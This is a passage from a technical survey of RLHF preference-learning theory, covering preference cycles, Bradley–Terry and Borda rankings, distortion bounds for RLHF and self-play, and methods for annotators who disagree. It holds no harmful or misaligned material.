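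But the expected share of triples that cycle stays at 1 in 18, however many responses there are. The theorem concerns the chance of finding at least one cycle, and a single cyclic triple among 4,060 makes a perfect ordering impossible, though a reward could still order almost every pair correctly. The share matters more for a reward model, and the shares measured in AI judges are mostly between a few per cent and about 20%.

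### Cycles caused by small panels

The annotators in this theorem all draw their rankings from the same Luce model, so they do not disagree systematically, and the population's pairwise preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The cycles appear only in the majority preferences of a small panel drawn from that population.

When three responses have Bradley–Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the majority preferences of three annotators form a cycle about 2.5% of the time. With 101 annotators, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

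If the responses are equally strong, the share of cyclic triples rises towards 8.8% as the panel grows, but the majorities become very narrow. A preference rate typically differs from 50% by five percentage points with 101 annotators and by half a point with 10,001. With a large panel, giving every response the same reward therefore fits the preference rates almost perfectly, even though the cycles remain.

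Whether such cycles matter depends on whose preferences the developer wants to represent. If the three annotators are the model's only users, the cycles are real. If the annotators stand in for a larger population, the cycles are sampling noise, and a reward model should smooth them out.

Lasting disagreement can create cycles in a population, as in the earlier example of three equal groups, but the shared strengths rule this out. Liu and colleagues come closer to that case by simulating populations divided at random among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of the divisions produce a majority cycle. The simulation treats every division as equally likely, and there is no reason to expect this of real populations.

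### From cycles to misfit

Liu and colleagues leave open how large the error of a reward model must be when preferences contain cycles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, proved a lower bound. For each triple, let

C = log-odds of a over b + log-odds of b over c + log-odds of c over a,

which is zero under Bradley–Terry. Let κ be the smallest value of P(1 − P) among the three pairs. If the features distinguish all the responses, and the reward predicts no pair to be more lopsided than it really is, then

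average KL divergence ≥ (1/18) · average of κC²,

where the averages run over randomly drawn pairs and triples.

The bound is fairly tight for a single cycle. When each majority is two thirds, the right-hand side is 0.053, and the best fit has a divergence of 0.057. When each majority is 51%, the right-hand side is only 0.0002. If 4% of triples are cycles and all others fit perfectly, the bound corresponds to a typical error in the predicted probabilities of about three percentage points with two-thirds majorities and 0.2 points with 51% majorities. We therefore can't infer much about misfit from the cycle rate without knowing the size of the majorities. Triples without a cycle can also add to the misfit, because C differs from zero whenever the log-odds fail to add up.

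Dong and colleagues also argue that richer features can increase a reward model's loss. A model whose features don't distinguish two responses averages over them, which can hide a cycle that better features would expose. The part of the loss that comes from cycles can therefore rise. But the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise if the richer features keep every distinction the old ones made, because the old reward is still available. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Where the features are nested in this way, as in their synthetic data, something other than cycles must explain that result, such as an imperfect fit.

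### A response that beats all others

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. If there are no ties and no winner, there must be a cycle, but a cycle does not rule out a winner. In an example from Liu and colleagues, majorities of 51%, 51% and 54% form a cycle among a, b and c, while a fourth response, d, beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks d first. Its predictions are off by about two percentage points on the three pairs in the cycle and are nearly exact on the others.

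The fit can also miss a winner when there is no cycle at all. Suppose two of five annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other three rank them c, a, b. Response c beats both of the others by three votes to two. Some reward orders all the majorities correctly, namely any that puts c above a and a above b. Maximum likelihood finds a different one:

| Preference | True rate | Bradley–Terry fit |
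|---|---|---|
| a over b | 100% | 82% |
| a over c | 40% | 58% |
| c over b | 60% | 78% |

The fit ranks a first because its unanimous win over b gives it the highest Borda score. The existence of a reward that ranks every pair as the majority does is therefore a much weaker condition than Bradley–Terry, and a method that assumes Bradley–Terry may not find the majority order even when one exists. Restricting the reward class can change the order again. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda result requires unrestricted rewards and that no rule limited to linear rewards can implement it.

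*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours instead of responses, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. But there is a case for a, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank c last. If those two dislike c strongly, a may well have the higher average utility, which majority votes do not measure.

### When each pair has only one label

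*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, based on how developers collect labels, for why reward modelling succeeds in practice even though it can ignore majorities. The paper assumes that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt, so every observed preference rate is 0 or 1. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the labels may contain cycles.

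Under this assumption, they prove that the Bradley–Terry fit is *Condorcet consistent*, meaning that it ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. It is also *pairwise majority consistent*, meaning that if the majorities form a ranking, the fit reproduces it. Both results hold because the fit ranks responses by their total wins when all pairs have the same number of labels. With one label per pair, a response that beats all n − 1 others has n − 1 wins, and every other response has at most n − 2.

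Maximum likelihood has no finite solution when a response wins every comparison, because raising its reward always lowers the loss. A small penalty on large rewards solves this and leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

A more serious limitation is that the "majority" in this theorem is a single vote. Suppose one of the five annotators above, chosen at random each time, judges each pair. The label favours c over a with probability 0.6 and c over b with probability 0.6, so c wins both comparisons 36% of the time. Response a wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and the fit gives all three responses the same reward. The fit respects the labels in every case, but it ranks c, the response that most annotators prefer, first only 36% of the time.

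The proof also gives each response its own reward, whereas a neural network shares what it learns across prompts. If the same three kinds of response recur under many prompts, the network effectively fits the pooled rates of 100%, 40% and 60%, and again ranks the responses in the order a, c, b.

The assumption describes real data collection fairly well. Data with two responses per prompt satisfy it trivially. Xiao and colleagues also point to OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, in which annotators ranked between four and nine responses. If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, every pair has one label, but the labels cannot form a cycle, so the theorem only guarantees that the fit reproduces that one person's ranking. That is not enough to explain why RLHF works for a population, and Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labelling.

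When each pair has several labels, they propose replacing them with one label for the majority's choice. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, c beats two responses, a beats one and b beats none, so c ranks first. If every annotator ranks all the responses, the method always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

The method needs many more labels, because a small panel often misidentifies which response a narrow majority prefers. It also discards the size of each majority, so it treats a 51% preference like a unanimous one. If three responses form a cycle, each beats one of the others, so the method cannot choose among them.

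### Mixing responses or settling on one

Self-play on a general preference model, in which two policies train against each other, handles a cycle differently. Ideally, it reaches the Nash equilibrium introduced earlier. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 90% of the time, b to c 60% and c to a 60%. Each response loses to one of the others, so the equilibrium policy must randomize among them.

In this example, every response wins exactly half its comparisons against a mixture of one sixth a, one sixth b and two thirds c. Response a beats b by a large margin and loses to c by a small one, but it meets c four times as often as b, so the two effects cancel.

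A Bradley–Terry fit to equally sampled pairs again ranks a first because of its large win over b. Reward maximization without a KL penalty then always gives a, although annotators prefer c to a 60% of the time. Adding the penalty keeps some variety. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, the trained policy gives a 48% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. This variety depends on the reference policy and the reward gaps, so unlike the equilibrium, it does not protect the policy from losing to c. If all three majorities are equal, as in the earlier cycle where each was 0.7, the response that reward maximization gives depends on how often annotators compare each pair.

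Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties or a penalty, the equilibrium consists of a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Mixing, which they present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only in a limited sense. With two responses and a 60–40 split, the equilibrium always gives the majority's choice. Even a response in a cycle can be left out. In their example, four responses form a cycle in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, yet the equilibrium gives one of them zero probability.

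They also argue that mixing will be the normal outcome, because a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely under their ranking model as responses are added. With three annotators and n responses, the chance of a winner falls roughly as 1/√n. This result again concerns majorities within a fixed panel. A preference model trained on labels from many annotators estimates the population's preference rates, which follow Bradley–Terry exactly in the Luce model. If a single response has the highest strength, it is the population's Condorcet winner, and self-play and reward maximization would both select it given accurate estimates and no KL penalty. The two methods can then differ only if cycles persist in the population, which requires something the Luce model leaves out, such as groups of annotators with different tastes.

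## Theorems on fitting one reward to people who disagree

Pooled labels can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each annotator follows it exactly. The pooled rate of preferring a to b is the average of σ(rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)) over annotators, where rᵢ is annotator i's reward and σ is the logistic function. Because σ is nonlinear, this rate generally differs from the one predicted by the average reward, which is σ of the average difference. With three or more responses, usually no single reward reproduces all the pooled rates.

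### How pooling discounts strong preferences

Suppose 30% of people prefer a to b by 10 units of reward, and the other 70% prefer b to a by 1 unit. The average reward favours a by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3. The minority chooses a almost every time and the majority chooses it 26.9% of the time, so a wins

0.3 × 0.99995 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 48.8%

of comparisons. The fitted reward therefore puts b ahead by about 0.05, and a policy that maximizes it always gives b.

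A stronger preference among the minority would barely raise a's win rate. At a gap of 10 they already choose a almost every time, so a gap of 1,000 would add less than 0.002 percentage points. The minority's size matters much more. If they made up 32% of the population instead of 30%, a would win most comparisons.

With only two responses, the Bradley–Terry model fits these labels perfectly, so no test of the model could reveal the problem. The misfit appears when we add a response c that everyone values exactly halfway between a and b. People then prefer a to c 56.2% of the time, c to b 56.2% of the time, and b to a 51.2% of the time. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though the population has only two groups and everyone in it follows Bradley–Terry.

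If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fit now ranks a first and b last. Adding a compromise response has reversed the fitted order of a and b, which now happens to match their order by average reward. But the fitted gap between a and b is only about 0.13, while the gap in average reward is 2.3.

When training includes a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap between responses affects the policy. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which takes average utility as the target for RLHF, points out that two rewards that rank responses the same way give the same policy without a penalty but generally not with one. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, compensates only if the reward is too small by the same factor everywhere, but the shrinkage depends on how much people disagree, which varies from prompt to prompt.

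### Borda scores and average utility

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement as a form of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, the criterion they used or a passing mood. In the paper's model, a person's choice is fixed once the hidden context is known.

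Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks responses by Borda score if annotators compare all pairs equally often, data are unlimited and the reward class contains every function. This matches the earlier result for responses sampled from a policy. They also show that when people disagree, a response's Borda score is its percentile in each person's own ranking, averaged over people. The score therefore doesn't reflect how strongly each person prefers one response to another.

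In one experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, responses are numbered from 0 to 1, and everyone values a response below 0.8 at its number. Half the people value a response numbered 0.8 or higher at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so its average utility still equals its number. Response 0.9 is at the 90th percentile for the first group and, counting each tie as half a win, at the 10th for the second. Its Borda score is therefore 0.5, the same as response 0.4's. The Borda score peaks just below 0.8, although the average utility is highest at 1. The utilities learned from simulated comparisons closely followed the Borda scores.

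The fit does rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, and a mild technical condition holds. The distribution can be normal or uniform, for example, so these requirements are weaker than the Gumbel condition that gives Bradley–Terry exactly, but they guarantee only the order. Every response must be equally controversial, and how much a person likes one response must not help predict how much they like another. Groups with stable tastes violate the second requirement, and the responses above 0.8 in the experiment violate both.

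A Bradley–Terry fit can rank the wrong response first even when the majority in every pair prefers the response with the higher average utility. In the earlier example of five annotators, two rank the responses a, b, c and three rank them c, a, b. The fit ranks a first, although a majority prefers c to each of the others. If the three who rank c first care much more about getting c than anyone cares about anything else, average utility ranks the responses c, a, b, which matches the majority preference in every pair.

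Whether discounting strong preferences is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. RLHF then teaches the assistant to leave them out, which harms the poorer students far more than it benefits the others. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

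Ranking by Borda score also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose the three annotators who favour c claim to prefer b to a. Response a then loses to both others, and c moves from second place to first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can rank average utilities correctly for every population if it sees comparisons without their hidden context, even if the number of comparisons is unlimited. When people always pick the response they like better, their labels do not show how strongly they prefer it.

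They therefore propose estimating a distribution of utilities for each response, which can at least flag responses that people may disagree about. They tested this on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, where half the labels reward helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The test was how often a reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one:

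| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed utility levels, scored by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same distribution, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new model did worse than the ordinary one when it scored each response by its mean utility. The improvement came from scoring each response by its worst plausible utility, which penalizes disputed responses. That may be a sensible way to treat harmful requests, but it does not maximize average utility.

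### How much average utility any method can lose

The impossibility result assumes that a person always makes the same choice in the same context. Bradley–Terry choices contain more information, because how often a person's choice changes depends on how strongly they prefer one option to the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much of the achievable average utility a method can obtain from such choices without knowing each person's utilities.

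In their model, each person gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers response y to response z with probability

σ(b · (u(y) − u(z))).

Here b is the *inverse temperature*, not a response, and it is the same for everyone. People choose almost at random when b is small and nearly always choose the response they like better when it is large. The analysis assumes a single prompt and unlimited data. A method's *distortion* is the largest factor by which it loses average utility in any population.

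Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

For b = 5, this is about 2.5. Suppose about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The majority's weak preference exactly cancels the minority's strong one, so every comparison is 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the labels don't reveal which response is special. If there are many responses, any method will probably miss it and get an average utility 2.5 times lower than the best available. An even weaker majority preference brings the ratio up to the bound of 2.53.

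If each person gives several comparisons, an elaborate method might find the special response from correlations among one person's answers. The bound still applies to methods that rarely or never choose a response that loses to all others by majority, which include both RLHF and self-play on win rates.

Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at least about b when b is large and at most the square of the formula above, so it grows no faster than b². DPO has the same distortion because it fits the same reward. Self-play achieves the best possible guarantee for every b. The values are as follows:

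| b | Rate of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Self-play, and the limit for any method | RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The guarantees are therefore better when choices are noisier. When b is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the full range of utility differences, so averaging choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging utilities. The formula measures how far the curve is from straight by dividing its slope at zero, b/4, by σ(b) − 1/2, the slope of the straight line between the curve's points at zero and at the largest possible difference.

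The proof for self-play is short. Write U(y) for the average utility of y. Because the curve lies between those two lines,

win rate of y over z − 1/2 ≤ (b/4) · U(y) − (σ(b) − 1/2) · U(z).

The same inequality holds for policies. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed policy, including the best one, meaning the one with the highest average utility. If y is the equilibrium policy and z is the best policy, the left side of the inequality is at least zero, so U(z)/U(y) is at most the ratio of the two slopes. The RLHF policy isn't guaranteed to win half its comparisons against the best policy. It only has the highest average win rate against the responses in the data, so its proof has to use the inequality twice, which squares the ratio in the bound.

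Self-play does not solve the problem of the 30% minority and the 70% majority. Dividing the rewards by 10 puts them on the scale from 0 to 1, with b = 10. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.30, and the majority's favourite has 0.07. Self-play and RLHF without a KL limit both choose the majority's favourite, so they lose a factor of 4.3 in average utility, close to the limit of 5 for any method.

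These ratios depend on which response counts as worth zero. If every response in that example were worth 0.5 more to everyone, people would make the same choices, but the ratio would fall from 4.3 to 1.4. Gölz and colleagues suggest b ≈ 4.6, which corresponds to people choosing the worst response over the best in 1% of comparisons. At that value, self-play achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility, which they consider a reasonable worst-case guarantee.

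### Why a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

Gölz and colleagues also proved that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in b when the policy must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. The result also applies to the usual KL penalty, because the penalized policy has the highest fitted reward among all policies no farther from the reference. For self-play, the bound of about b/2 still holds.

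Their construction uses three kinds of response, a, c and d. Take b = 10. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and d at 0, but about one person in 2,200 values d at 1 and the other two at 0. The average utility of a is then about 220 times that of d, and people prefer a to d 73% of the time.

However, d beats c in 0.050% of comparisons, because of the few people who love d, while a beats c in only 0.035%. If c appears in the data more than about 3,100 times as often as either a or d, the comparisons with c outweigh the direct comparisons between a and d, and the fitted reward ranks d above a.

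Without a KL limit the mistake would be harmless, because RLHF would choose c, which has both the highest fitted reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy gives a and d half the time each and almost never gives c. A KL limit of log 2 is just large enough to let the policy always give a or always give d, but too small to let it give c often. RLHF must then choose mainly between a and d, which the fitted reward ranks in the wrong order. It gives d nearly every time, while the best allowed policy gives a, so RLHF loses a factor of about 220.

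This case is extreme because the data must be full of a response, c, that the reference policy almost never gives. If the reference policy gives c with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the loss is close to the full factor of 220. At 10⁻²⁰ the factor is only about 4, because RLHF then uses some of its KL allowance to give c more often and still sometimes gives response a.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, confirmed that the exponential distortion comes from the mismatch between the data distribution and the reference policy. They analysed a version of RLHF that truncates the fitted rewards before optimizing the policy. In a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion is of order b · B, up to logarithmic factors, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and under the reference policy. When the two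 distributions match, the distortion is of order b, the same as for self-play. The exponential result is therefore a weak argument against RLHF when developers sample both responses from the model they are about to train, but a stronger one when they reuse comparisons between other models' responses.

Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of RLHF also has no upper bound, for any b and even without a KL limit, if developers can choose which responses to pair instead of sampling the two independently. Take b = 5 and three equal groups who all value the first response at 0.333. A second response is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the other two. Its average utility is slightly lower, at 0.325, but people prefer it to the first 50.9% of the time. Repeating this step, each time at the expense of the group that currently has the most, produces a chain in which each response beats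 the one before it but has a lower average utility. If annotators compare almost only neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step. RLHF then picks the last response, whose average utility approaches zero as the chain grows.

All of these are worst cases, and none of the theorems estimates how much average utility RLHF loses in a typical population.

### Guarantees for separate groups

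A policy can do well on average and still serve a minority poorly. If developers know something about each user, such as their age or chosen settings, the policy can give different groups different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, proved that one policy can achieve the self-play bound for every group at once, where each group's result is compared with that of the best fixed policy for that group.

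This is easy if the groups do not overlap, because developers can run self-play separately for each. If they do overlap, a user such as a young parent belongs to both "young" and "parents" but receives only one response. Treating every combination as a separate group would split the data too finely, since 20 groups can form about a million combinations. The method, GLHF, instead keeps one policy per group. For each user, it mixes the policies of that user's groups and then uses the user's single comparison to update all of those policies. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

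The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. If almost all of them have the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1, for any value of b.

Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion in two sets of ratings, which they treated as utilities and used to simulate one comparison per person. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and the six overlapping groups included the whole population and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, under sixteen descriptions of imaginary people. The table gives the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over repeated runs:

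| Policy | Coffee ratings | Ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Self-play for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Both methods that ignored groups raised average utility across all coffee drinkers but lowered it for several subgroups. The worst-off group was better off with a random coffee than with either method's policy.

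The simulated people in these runs always chose the option they had rated higher, breaking ties at random. This corresponds to an infinite b, for which the general bound guarantees nothing, but the measured distortions were small. At b = 4, GLHF with groups still had lower distortion than self-play, with 1.09 compared with 1.27 for coffee and 1.06 compared with 1.32 for the answers.

The small numbers do not mean that distortion is usually small in RLHF. A policy that served every coffee equally often already came within 12% of the best allowed policy for its worst-off group, so there was little utility to lose. Brodkey and colleagues did not test a Bradley–Terry fit, and they chose among four or six fixed options instead of training a language model. They selected the coffee groups partly by judgement after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and included some whose tastes differed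 from the population average. This probably made the advantage of using groups look larger than it would be for arbitrary groups.

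## Guarantees for methods that model differences between annotators

The groupwise guarantees of the previous section require developers to know which groups a person belongs to. Developers usually don't know this and have to infer people's tastes from the comparisons. Whether this is possible depends on how many answers each person gives and how many responses each question shows.

### What one comparison per person reveals

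Suppose everyone in a population follows Bradley–Terry, but half like brevity and half like detail. The first half gives brief, medium and detailed responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the second half gives them the opposite rewards. The brief response beats the medium one 88.1% of the time in the first half and 11.9% in the second, so 50% overall, and every other pair also splits evenly. A population in which nobody cares about length produces the same rates.

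*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses a construction of this kind to prove that one binary comparison per person cannot identify the distribution of tastes, even with infinitely many people. In its model, each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights vary between people.

The average taste is easier to learn. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proved that one comparison per person identifies the average weights, and therefore the response with the highest average utility. This is consistent with the impossibility results of the previous section because the paper assumes that people always choose the response they like better, that developers can vary the features in every direction, and that everyone's weight vector has the same length.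 The equal-length assumption rules out a minority that cares far more than everyone else about everything.

Linear rewards can also help under Bradley–Terry when some people care more than others. In the earlier example, 30% of people prefer a to b by 10 and the rest prefer b to a by 1, so a wins only 48.8% of comparisons. If a response's features lie a tenth of the way from b to a, the reward gaps between it and b are only 1 and −0.1, and it beats b 55.2% of the time. Because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps, comparisons between very similar responses can reveal the average reward, provided rewards are linear in the features.

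Without such structure, the earlier impossibility result applies. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends it to any continuous function that maps reward differences to preference rates. *The Sign Estimator* targets the same average but assumes that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*), which excludes cases like the 30% minority.

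### Several comparisons per person

A second answer from the same person separates the two populations in the brevity example. If we ask people twice to compare the brief and medium responses, they repeat their answer 79% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the indifferent one. Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, and extended this result to Bradley–Terry choices. If answers are noiseless, one question per person is enough when it asks whether they *strongly* prefer one response, for almost any threshold of "strongly". Many developers already collect such answers but discard the information about how strong the preference is.

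Repeating questions also helps to explain a split vote. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from forced choices that hide the lack of a clear preference. It studies repeated questions and an option to abstain as ways to tell the two apart.

Two answers per person are not enough if utilities can vary arbitrarily between people and responses. Aiyer and Shao study this case, assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known inverse temperature b. To rank options whose average utilities differ by at least g, the number of repeats per person has to grow as log(1/g). This is because the probability of any pattern of d answers is a polynomial of degree at most d in the person's choice probability p, but the utility difference, log(p/(1 − p))/b, is not a polynomial in p. Two populations can therefore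 produce every pattern of d answers equally often even though their average utilities rank the options differently.

The same mathematics suggests an estimator, because

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here pᵏ is the probability that one option wins k times in a row, so d repeats give an unbiased estimate of the first d terms. The total of the missing terms shrinks exponentially with d, but slowly when b is large. For a gap of 0.05, the error bound in the proof is small enough after 14 repeats at b = 1, 29 at b = 2 and about 450 at b = 5, though better estimators may need fewer.

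Aiyer and Shao also propose a version that stops after a random number of repeats and gives more weight to the long runs it observes. In simulations, it needed only 1 to 2.24 repeats per person on average, although a few people still had to answer many times. For comparison, Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and users chose their own prompts.

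### Choices among three responses

Asking each person to pick a favourite from three responses can replace repeated questions. In the divided population, 44.1% of people pick the brief response, 11.7% the medium one and 44.1% the detailed one. In the indifferent population, a third of people pick each response.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. It implies that one such choice per person identifies the distribution of weights, given infinitely many people. The conditions are:

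- each person's rewards are linear in known features, and each person chooses according to Plackett–Luce;
- the features vary in every direction around zero;
- the prompts and responses people see are independent of their tastes;
- very large weights are rare enough that the averages of their powers determine the distribution.

The number of types need not be limited. The independence condition would fail if, for example, users wrote their own prompts and users with different tastes asked about different things.

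*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that pairwise comparisons cannot identify correlations between the rewards of different responses, but best-of-three choices can. The paper also gives an efficient estimator with finite-sample guarantees.

Relying on Plackett–Luce is a weakness, because showing three responses at once makes decoy effects possible. For example, a compromise effect would raise the medium response's share and make the divided population look less divided than it is.

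Developers can avoid the third response by collecting many binary comparisons from each person. But determining a person's weights then requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features, which can mean thousands for a language model.

### Personal weights on shared features

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, reduce the number of weights per person. A shared function compresses the d features of a response into k new ones, where k is much smaller than d. Annotator i has a personal vector θᵢ of k weights, and the reward is

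rᵢ(x,y) = θᵢ · ψ(φ(x,y)),

where φ gives the original features and ψ is the shared function. The learner fits ψ and all the personal weights together by maximum likelihood, which requires knowing who gave each label. It then chooses a pessimistic policy for each person, as in the standard proof.

With M people and n comparisons from each, the loss for any one person is at most about

C · K · √(k · log(N/δ)/(Mn) + (k + log(M/δ))/n).

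As before, K measures coverage and N the size of the reward class. C includes the slope of the logistic curve, and a small regularization term is left out. The first term under the root accounts for the error in learning the shared function from everyone's data, and the second for the error in learning one person's weights from that person's data.

If ψ is linear, log N is roughly (dk + Mk) times a logarithm, with Md replacing dk + Mk if each person has a separate reward on the original features. With M = 1,000 people, d = 4,096 features and k = 10, that means about 51,000 weights instead of 4.1 million. If each person gives 100 comparisons, there are about two comparisons per weight instead of one for every 41 weights.

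But recruiting more annotators cannot make up for having too little data from each one. Park and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the worst-case loss below a constant times K · √(k/n), however many annotators (M) there are. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons per person. For someone who was not an annotator, the learner can keep ψ fixed and fit only the k personal weights, with nearly the same guarantee.

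The theorem assumes that each person's true reward has the form above, but not that people fall into types. It also assumes that a known curve, such as the logistic one, turns reward differences into preference rates, that the personal weights spread over all k directions, and that the data determine ψ up to a rotation. The spread assumption is hardest to meet for small minorities. If only five of the 1,000 annotators care about whether a text works with a screen reader, the data may contain too little information to learn that feature, in which case the estimated rewards for those five people will be wrong too.

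*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) relaxes the linear form by letting each person's score be an unknown function of a few hidden features of the item. Each person's choices still follow Bradley–Terry. Learning everyone's scores jointly again reduces the number of comparisons needed from each person.

### Clusters of annotators

Training a separate language model for every user is rarely practical, so Park and colleagues also analyse a method that sorts people into G clusters. It fits one reward per cluster and assigns each person to the cluster whose reward makes their answers most probable. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the average loss per person is at most

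[(kG · log(n/k) + log(G/δ))/n + k · log(N/δ)/(Mn) + D²]^(1/4).

D measures how much people's preferences differ from the pooled preferences of their cluster. It is the largest difference in average log-likelihood that any reward in the class can produce, averaged over people. The developer chooses the number of clusters, G, and the true number of types need not be finite. Adding clusters lowers D but raises the first term.

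If the people in a cluster differ, the error bound approaches √D instead of zero as the data grow, so this bound also has a misfit term. The fourth root also slows convergence. Where the first term dominates, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons per person, compared with four times as many for personal weights. Park and colleagues attribute part of the slower rate to the need to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. For the same reason, the method does not use pessimism, and the data must cover every policy well, not just the best one.

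EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each of a fixed number of types, instead of assigning each annotator to one type. It alternates between estimating these probabilities and training one policy per type with DPO, weighting each annotator's labels by the probabilities. It is not guaranteed to find the right types. It can converge to a poor solution, and the result depends on the starting point.

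### Combining separate rewards with a welfare rule

A developer who must deploy one policy can learn the personal rewards first and then combine them. Park and colleagues consider the family

R_α(y) = (1/α) · log(average of e^(α · rᵢ(y)) over people).

This becomes the average reward as α approaches zero and the reward of the worst-off person as α goes to minus infinity, so α expresses how much the developer cares about inequality. For any fixed α, the guarantee has essentially the same two terms as the one for personal weights.

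But comparisons do not determine the level of a person's reward, and every rule in this family except the average depends on that level. In the example of the 30% minority, we can shift each person's rewards so that either a or b has reward zero for everyone, without changing anyone's choice probabilities. At α = −1, if b has reward zero, the combined reward of a is −0.64, so b is better. If a has reward zero, the combined reward of b is −8.8, so a is better.

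Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a rule must rank responses the same way for all rewards consistent with the preferences, then under weak conditions it has to be a weighted sum of people's rewards plus a constant. This rules out maximizing the reward of the worst-off person. The average is the natural choice among these sums, because any other counts some people more than others. Developers who want to protect the worst-off therefore need a convention for comparing reward levels between people, such as giving everyone's least preferred response a reward of zero.

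A welfare rule can also give annotators a reason to exaggerate. In a method that Park and colleagues describe, annotators report probabilities instead of choices. The rule takes the lowest probability reported for each response, then rescales these to sum to one. Suppose there are two responses, and one annotator gives response A a probability of 60% while everyone else gives it 20%. The combined probability is 33%. If the first annotator reports about 87% instead, the result is the 60% they wanted, however many others disagree. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the harm their reports do to others. They prove that honest reporting is then each annotator's best strategy, but note that most RLHF systems make no such charges.

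### Training one policy for everyone

Shirali and colleagues ask what DPO can achieve when the goal is a high average reward and the policy does not know who the user is. The best such policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(average reward/β) and then normalizes. In the population divided over brevity, all three responses have an average reward of zero, so the best policy is the reference policy even with perfect information, and only personalization would help those users.

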